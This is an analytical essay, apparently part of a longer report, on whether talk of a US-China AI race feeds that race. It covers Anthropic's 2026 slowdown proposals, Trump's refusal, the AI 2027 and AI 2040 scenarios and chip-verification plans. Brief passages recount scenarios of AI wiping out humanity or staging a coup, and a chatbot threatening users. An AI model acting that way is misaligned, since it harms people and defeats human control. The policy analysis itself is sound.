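Critics of race language can cite this episode as a warning. Companies founded on safety spent years saying that America had to stay ahead of China, and when they later asked for a slower pace, the president used the same argument against them. Another interpretation is that Trump and Beijing would have refused anyway, because of money and rivalry.

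The order of events favours the second reading in Trump's case. He could have learned the argument from many people. Altman warned intelligence officials about a Chinese project in 2017, before most of the public examples, but they don't seem to have believed him. By the time Amodei argued publicly for a lead in 2024, Zuckerberg had already cited China to argue against regulation, and a national commission had recommended export controls. Trump ordered a plan for American "dominance" in AI in his first week back in office, and he cited the lead over China in May 2026, before Anthropic had asked for any slowdown.

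He also did not quote Anthropic's words back at it when he spoke to reporters in Ireland. No prominent opponent seems to have asked how a slowdown fitted with the company's May paper on keeping a lead, although that would have been an obvious way to embarrass Amodei.

Trump also said that the dangers wouldn't happen. Someone who believes that has no reason to slow down, even without competition from China. A lot of money was also at stake, since Axios put the share of the stock market tied to AI at roughly 40 per cent. Sacks had reportedly warned Trump in May about handing China the lead, but in June he accused Anthropic of trying to crush cheaper competitors. His conclusion didn't depend on either argument, so he could switch between them.

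Some critics did not mention China. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares, and asked why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. The accord signed twelve days later did little to address that question.

The first reading better explains what other opponents said. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, endorsed Trump's slogan and said the race could be won either by owning the open models that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. The argument for owning the models is commercial, like Sacks's. The argument about superintelligence comes from the idea that whoever gets it first wins, which Bostrom, Aschenbrenner and other people worried about AI did much to spread.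 Leavy left out their warning that the winner might lose control of the superintelligence.

Anthropic's words also gave more support to the Chinese charge of containment than to Trump's charge. Amodei promised that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". After his essay, his company asked the government to block sales of the best chips to China. A Chinese editor could present this as a plan to keep China behind without inventing anything. But Xi Jinping had already accused the United States of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" in March 2023, and state media would probably have used the word "containment" for any American proposal that came with export controls.

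Trump would almost certainly have refused a slowdown even if Anthropic had never mentioned China. The company's earlier arguments did more to weaken its reply to him than to cause his refusal. Someone who thought the US lead over China didn't matter could have said so, but Amodei thinks it matters a great deal. He therefore had to show that his plan would preserve the lead, which let Trump set the standard the plan had to meet.

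### Do Anthropic's positions fit together?

In *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, Puel (2026) introduced the September essay by asking whether Amodei was changing his doctrine. Anthropic's main statements of 2026 set different conditions for slowing down.

| Month | What Anthropic or Amodei wanted | What slowing depended on |
|---|---|---|
| May | An American lead of 12 to 24 months over China | Having a large enough lead |
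| June | An option to slow or pause | Other frontier developers verifiably doing the same |
| September | A slower pace, starting now | Coordination among democracies, then with China if possible |
| November | A law with speed limits and outside evaluators | Congress passing it |

The first two conditions are compatible. A company can sensibly slow down if its rivals are far behind or if it knows that they are slowing too. A large lead would make the June offer easier to carry out, because the offer applied only to developers "at or near the frontier", and Chinese companies two years behind would no longer be near it.

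The slowdown Amodei asked for in the September essay seems to need the lead he was still trying to create in May, unless China slows down as well. In May, Anthropic estimated that the best Chinese models were only several months behind. Suppose the lead is six months and American companies are a year of full-speed work away from a dangerous level of AI. If they work at half speed, they gain the extra year Amodei wants and get there in 24 months, but Chinese companies working at full speed get there in 18. If the American lead were 18 months, the Chinese companies would need 30 months and the Americans would still be ahead.

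Anthropic has a partial answer. It believes Chinese companies stay close through distillation and restricted chips. If so, they would have less to copy when American progress slowed, and better enforcement would hold them back further, so the gap might survive. This depends on how much Chinese progress comes from copying, which is one of the points Jeff Ding disputes.

Amodei's language about pausing also changed. In June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option to pause. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since someone can want the option to pause and still think using it would be a bad idea. But a government deciding whether to invest in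 ways to verify a pause could reasonably wonder whether Anthropic still wanted that option.

In the same essay he rejected the common interpretation that Anthropic's "race to the top" strategy is an attempt to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes an unsafe one. He conceded that setting an example works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. He also said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

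His proposals still require much more of China than of the United States. While the two countries negotiated, Washington would keep its export controls and American companies would try to keep their lead. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the laggard races even if the leader pauses, and China would be in that position. To persuade China not to race, the United States would have to offer it something worth more than the chance to catch up. Amodei has said more about how to keep the lead than about what the United States would offer.

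## Can people warn about a race without feeding it?

Anyone who asks for a coordinated slowdown has to explain why companies and governments can't each slow down alone. The usual explanation, which the July 2026 petition also gave, is that they are in a race. If talk of a race helps to cause one, people who want to stop the race may make it worse each time they give this explanation.

### Would the pressure exist if nobody mentioned it?

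One defence of race language is that competitive pressure doesn't come from words. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives the example of the Ford Pinto. Americans bought more foreign cars during the 1960s, so Ford planned to design and build a new model in only 25 months. It delivered the car early, with the petrol tank in a dangerous place. Ford's managers could see the competition in their own sales figures, so they didn't need anyone to tell them they were in a race.

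AI companies can read what their rivals say. When Microsoft launched an AI search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced, "A race starts today." Within weeks, Microsoft's chatbot had threatened users. ChatGPT had already alarmed Google before Nadella spoke, so Google's managers probably learned nothing new from his choice of words.

Some hawks think language has just as little to do with the pressure between countries. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, traces the technology race to a disagreement between the United States and China about how to organise the world, and sees AI as one way to win it. On this view, the rivalry would continue unchanged if people used different words for it.

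The case against race language also faces a practical objection. Governments agree to limit a weapon because they can say what they fear from it. If nobody may describe the competition that makes AI companies cut corners, nobody can explain why those companies need inspectors or why one country's rules won't be enough.

The first objection works much better for companies than for governments. Ford could count imported cars, but nobody can measure a rival's progress towards AGI, so governments depend far more on what people tell them. The second objection seems right, but it only defends describing the race, not urging someone to win it.

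### Three statements

Critics of race talk sometimes merge three statements: "there is a race", "the race is dangerous" and "we must win the race". Verity Harding, DeepMind's first global head of policy, now directs the project behind the Cambridge anthology on the AI arms race. In BCG Henderson Institute's interview *AI Needs You with Verity Harding*, she said that "we're making it true by using the analogy". Taken literally, her criticism would apply even to the historian Niall Ferguson, who warned of "two barely controlled AI races" in a paper where he regrets how little sign there is of an arms control agreement (Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*).

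"There is a race" is a factual claim. It is true of the leading American companies, but on the evidence so far, China was not racing to build AGI in 2024. Merton's argument applies only where the claim is false, although an accurate report can still make a rivalry fiercer.

Grace adds that "it's a race" can mean either that people are hurrying or that hurrying is in their interest. She imagines chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but it can't win them a prize, so the event isn't really a chess tournament. People who say "it's a race" to excuse the risks they impose on others, or to explain why coordination is hopeless, need the second meaning but usually have evidence only for the first.

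Saying "the race is dangerous" has the opposite effect. In the example with two governments, we can represent the danger by subtracting one point from each payoff from racing. This lowers the trust a government needs to hold back from 2/3 to 1/3. A government that heard both statements and saw a 0.6 chance that its rival would show restraint would therefore still hold back.

"We must win the race" is a demand rather than a prediction, so strictly speaking it can't be a self-fulfilling prophecy. It probably still does the most harm, because a government's own officials hear that the prize justifies great risks, and foreign officials learn, correctly, that somebody powerful wants to beat them.

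So the self-fulfilling argument counts heavily against the third statement, and against the first when it is false, but hardly at all against the second. But saying that a race is dangerous implies that there is one, and listeners may remember only that there is a race.

### The 2023 overview

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote their overview for the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and they clearly wanted to prevent a race. They list an AI race as one of four sources of catastrophe, alongside malicious use, accidents in organisations and AI that escapes control. They recommend safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI.

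But one of their examples could serve as an argument for racing. They imagine military leaders who think that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superhuman AI, and that not doing so carries a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. They write that such leaders might rationally accept a 10 per cent risk of human extinction.

The example is meant to show that sensible people can cause a disaster together. A general who believed the figures would still automate the weapons. But the 99 per cent chance of defeat from refraining depends on the unstated assumption that the enemy will automate anyway. An agreement that both sides could check would change that figure. Hendrycks and colleagues say a paragraph or two later that cooperation would be rational for everybody, and their warning works if readers get that far.

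### "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a far more widely read warning, came out in April 2025 as a story. In it, an invented American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research and win "twin arms races" against China and its American competitors. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had left OpenAI over safety concerns and founded the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group.

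In the chapter "China Wakes Up", set in mid-2026, China's leader has always preferred factories to software but gives in to hawks who warn him about the race to AGI. He nationalises AI research and sends most new chips to a site at the world's largest nuclear power plant, while his spies plan to steal OpenBrain's model. The story later splits into a "race" ending, in which AI wipes out humanity, and a "slowdown" ending, in which people keep control of it.

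The group wrote the race ending first and added the hopeful one later. It said that its goal was accuracy and that it was not recommending the scenario. In a footnote quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, it also denied attempting a self-fulfilling prophecy and added, "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass!"

Critics thought this was not enough. A contributor to Reboot's *The future is constructed not predicted* asked why the group, if it wanted to prevent these events, hadn't shown where people could change their course. Inference Magazine's review, *AI 2027*, notes that when a whistleblower in the scenario finally reveals the race, other countries find they can do nothing to stop it. By contrast, *Thoughts on AI 2027* praised the scenario but called the race ending the only realistic path in it. That post came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is deeply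 pessimistic about controlling superintelligence.

The complaint about inevitability is largely fair. Even in the slowdown ending, some people beg for more time in April 2028 and don't get it, because the Chinese company is close behind and "the U.S. must prevail". The two countries do sign a treaty, but their AI systems negotiate it. An official in Beijing would find little comfort in the result, because by about 2030 American and Chinese AI systems have arranged a coup against the Communist Party, and most countries join a world government under obvious American control. The AI Futures Project says on the *AI 2027* website that it doesn't endorse many of the actions in either ending, but this reminder comes after a very long story.

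Vice President Vance told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. When the interviewer asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. American politicians had been giving that answer for years, so it would be unfair to blame the scenario for it. But Vance had read one of the most detailed warnings about racing and still saw China as the main obstacle to stopping.

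### When a warning prevents what it predicts

China has not started a central AGI project on the scenario's schedule. If it starts one later, it will be hard to tell whether Kokotajlo and colleagues foresaw the project or helped to provoke it. King and Mertens, who study the ethics of prediction, point out that self-fulfilling prophecies give no error signal. When one comes true, people take it as proof of the forecaster's skill and rarely ask whether the prediction was also a cause. A group that wants to be judged by its accuracy could therefore get credit for a race it had encouraged.

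Conversely, a warning that prevents harm can seem mistaken afterwards. Programmers spent years repairing computers that might have failed at the start of 2000, little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. They may have been partly right, since some countries that spent much less also had few problems.

Whether a warning helps cause the danger it describes depends largely on what each listener can do alone to stay safe. People who hear that a river will flood can build a higher levee. But the depositors in Merton's bank run can protect themselves only by withdrawing their money before others do. A government that believes its rival is racing is usually in a similar position, and will speed up its AI development unless it has some other way to be safe.

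Merton thought bank runs could be remedied without stopping people from talking about banks. He observed that far fewer American banks failed after the government began to insure deposits. Insured depositors could hear an alarming rumour and leave their money where it was. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a reliable way for governments to check on each other, so that they could find out whether a rumour about a rival was true.

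The effect of a warning also depends on who hears it and what they think the danger is. If only American officials are worried about losing control of AI, they may still hurry because they expect Chinese officials not to share the worry. If officials in both countries are worried, and each side knows that the other is, each has a reason to believe that the other would keep to an agreement. "AI 2027" described the danger well but proposed nothing to reassure countries that they could safely slow down, as deposit insurance reassures people that they can safely leave their money in a bank.

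### "AI 2040: Plan A"

In July 2026, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. This time the group calls its scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". Axios' *First look* quotes its central proposal, a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries advance slowly instead of racing in secret.

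Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote "AI 2027" and contributed some of the writing to the new plan, explains the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The agreement is supposed to work even if each country expects the other to cheat:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few factories can make them.
2. They trace existing chips through customer records and by looking for data centres that use as much electricity as a city. The group estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent.
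3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can see what the other is doing. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.

A country with ten million advanced chips could hide 150,000 of them in the missing 1.5 per cent, more than the 100,000 in the clusters that American companies were building in early 2025. The group calculates that such a secret project would still need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage.

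That calculation is one reason the plan doesn't aim for a much longer delay. Treaties also tend to collapse, and better chips and algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous AI on hardware too small to detect. Under the plan, the governments therefore raise a shared limit on capabilities together until the mid-2030s, then stop at about the level of the most brilliant humans. They keep these systems locked in guarded data centres and use them to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

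Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as essentially an arms control deal that lets both countries take their time without worrying that the other is cutting corners. Because inspectors would watch nearly all the chips, the plan depends less than Katzke and Futerman do on a superintelligence project looking different from ordinary commercial AI.

Plan A even answers part of the hawks' argument. The National Institute for Public Policy expects agreements to hurt the United States more than China, because China has a record of benefiting from trade agreements while avoiding their enforcement. Plan A assumes that China will cheat as much as it can. A hawk could still doubt that China would let foreign auditors into its data centres, or act on what they found.

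The harder problem is why the United States would agree. Alexander says that China might welcome an enforced tie because it is losing, but an American president would be giving up a lead. The group avoids this problem by assuming that America makes only good decisions. It has explained how restraint could be safe for both countries, but has said much less about how to persuade a president who wants to keep that lead.

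One reader raised a related difficulty in a comment on the group's announcement. Most politicians see AI and China as separate subjects, the reader wrote, and only someone who already believes in a race to superintelligence would see why a deal with China was necessary. Plan A therefore relies on the first two statements. Its supporters have to convince politicians that there is a race before they can offer a way out of it, and a politician who is convinced may choose a different response.

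In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, another reader thought that monitoring chips would fail if someone published a much more efficient way to train AI. The reader wanted security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading dangerous ideas. Kokotajlo answered that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The reader also admitted that if Washington hid research from foreign governments, those governments would probably invest more in their own. Secrecy meant to slow the race could therefore speed it up, even if nobody called it a race.

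### Defending safety inside the race

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), Alexander accepts "the race framework as a given" in the first footnote, then argues that safety rules would barely affect the race.

Alexander looked at what the main American safety bills required, such as publishing a safety policy, protecting whistleblowers and testing whether a model could help cause mass casualties. He estimated that two non-profits running similar tests had annual budgets of $5 million and $15 million. He assumed that a large company might spend $25 million, at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion he expected the next big OpenAI model to cost. People at AI companies told him to multiply by ten to allow for delay and complexity, which raised the estimate to 1 per cent of the model's cost. He added another 1 per cent for rules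 that campaigners were likely to ask for next.

Alexander estimates that the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China, and he equates that advantage with a lead of one to two years. A 2 per cent cost from safety rules would reduce the advantage to about 9.8 times. If each doubling of the advantage adds the same amount of time to the lead, the rules would shorten it by about three to six days.

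He contrasts this with selling advanced chips to China, which could cut the advantage to about twofold, a loss of 8 to 17 months on the same scale. Yet David Sacks opposed safety rules because he feared losing the race, while working to loosen the chip controls. Alexander also thinks some safety measures would help the United States stay ahead. For example, California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect their models from theft, and devices that report a chip's location would make smuggling harder.

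This approach has an advantage with hawkish readers, who can accept it without giving up any of their beliefs about China. It also shows that some people who invoke the race don't act as if they believe in it. But there is little sign that it changed policy. The Trump administration later loosened the chip controls and shortened its voluntary safety review.

The figures also cover only light rules. The voluntary review in Trump's June 2026 order can take up to 30 days, much longer than three to six days, though the loss would be smaller than it looks because a company can train its next model while it waits. Nobody could use the 2 per cent figure to defend a slowdown to half speed.

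Alexander concedes that if safety rules one day became strong enough to slow American AI substantially, and China had solved its chip shortage by then, the threat from China would be a relevant reply. A safety advocate who has argued for years that precautions are acceptable because they don't affect America's lead will find it awkward to ask for a precaution that does affect it. Amodei faced much the same difficulty in September 2026.

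In making this argument, Alexander also repeats the most harmful of the three statements. He writes that safety advocates "actually want to win the race with China", because people who take superintelligence seriously don't want dictators to have it. He has made all three statements in different places, and they are consistent, since someone can prefer an agreement and still want to win if there isn't one. But most readers won't see all the articles, and a Chinese official who saw only this one would learn that even the people worried about AI want to beat China.

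### Other ways to describe it

Katja Grace proposed a different image in a 2023 article for Time, "AI Is Not an Arms Race". A crowd stands on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by walking carefully, but one person thinks that somebody else may run, and that he could do it more carefully himself. If he runs, the ice may break under all of them.

Her image keeps the competition and the danger but removes the idea that the fastest person wins. She argues that one side can win an ordinary arms race, whereas the winner of an AI race may be the AI. She also asks who gains from race language. Whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter a great deal to investors, but it hardly matters to most other people.

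In 2026 Grace offered another image, of cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can do the same, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. Both images depend on the listener believing that the ice is thin or that the horses may contain soldiers. Trump, who said that the dangers "won't happen", could accept either comparison and still tell everyone to hurry.

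In 2018, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested presenting AI as a shared priority for the good of the whole world. AI companies had already been talking that way before the change of tone that Werner noticed. But friendly language did not stop OpenAI's founders from racing Google, and it may have made the race harder for outsiders to see.

In the Cambridge anthology of June 2026, the contributors mostly want to move the discussion away from winning. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's summary, Harding's own essay accepts that countries will compete over AI but warns that the arms-race label encourages nationalism and leaves less room for countries such as Britain. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that she would rather compare AI with the Space Race, in which diplomacy turned a dangerous rivalry into one with rules. The comparison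 has some merit, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear weapons in space in 1967, while both were still trying to reach the Moon. But the Space Race had a finish line, and politicians who mention it usually want to be first.

The economist Diane Coyle prefers to compare AI with electricity. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), she suggests that people see companies competing for market share and wrongly assume that countries are in the same position. Electricity took decades to raise productivity, and governments that wanted the benefits had to invest in using it. This is good advice for a country without a frontier developer. It is less likely to persuade people who expect AI to automate AI research, since she dismisses the idea of superintelligence arriving next year as fanciful.

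Turobov (2026) offers more evidence than the other Cambridge writers. For *Beyond the AI arms race*, he and his colleagues analysed 1,041 policy documents from international bodies including the United Nations, NATO and the African Union. They found these bodies converging on similar aims, such as holding people accountable for automated decisions, protecting data and helping workers adapt, although they had expected US-China rivalry to have split them into camps. The bodies use different methods to pursue these aims. For example, Asia-Pacific governments in APEC emphasise keeping the final say with human officials, while ASEAN, the South-East Asian bloc, wants citizens to know when AI affects a decision about them.

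His finding is slightly awkward for critics of race talk, because all this cooperation developed while the race narrative was spreading. It also concerns the easier part of the problem, since countries can agree that citizens deserve an explanation without agreeing on how fast anybody may build superintelligence.

Other writers still describe a competition but avoid the term "arms race". In an interview with Rodriguez, the defence analyst Paul Scharre disputes the term because AI accounts for only about 1 per cent of the US defence budget. He sees a contest over which armed forces can put the technology to use. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, suggest "geopolitical innovation race", which sounds less like preparation for war but still presents AI development as a race.

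Grace, Coyle and Turobov argue for their wording but don't test whether it changes anybody's mind. Zhang and Dafoe's survey experiment can't settle the question either. Researchers would learn more by giving two groups of officials the same facts about Chinese and American AI, describing the situation to one group as a race and to the other as a crowd on thin ice, and asking both whether they would support a verified slowdown.
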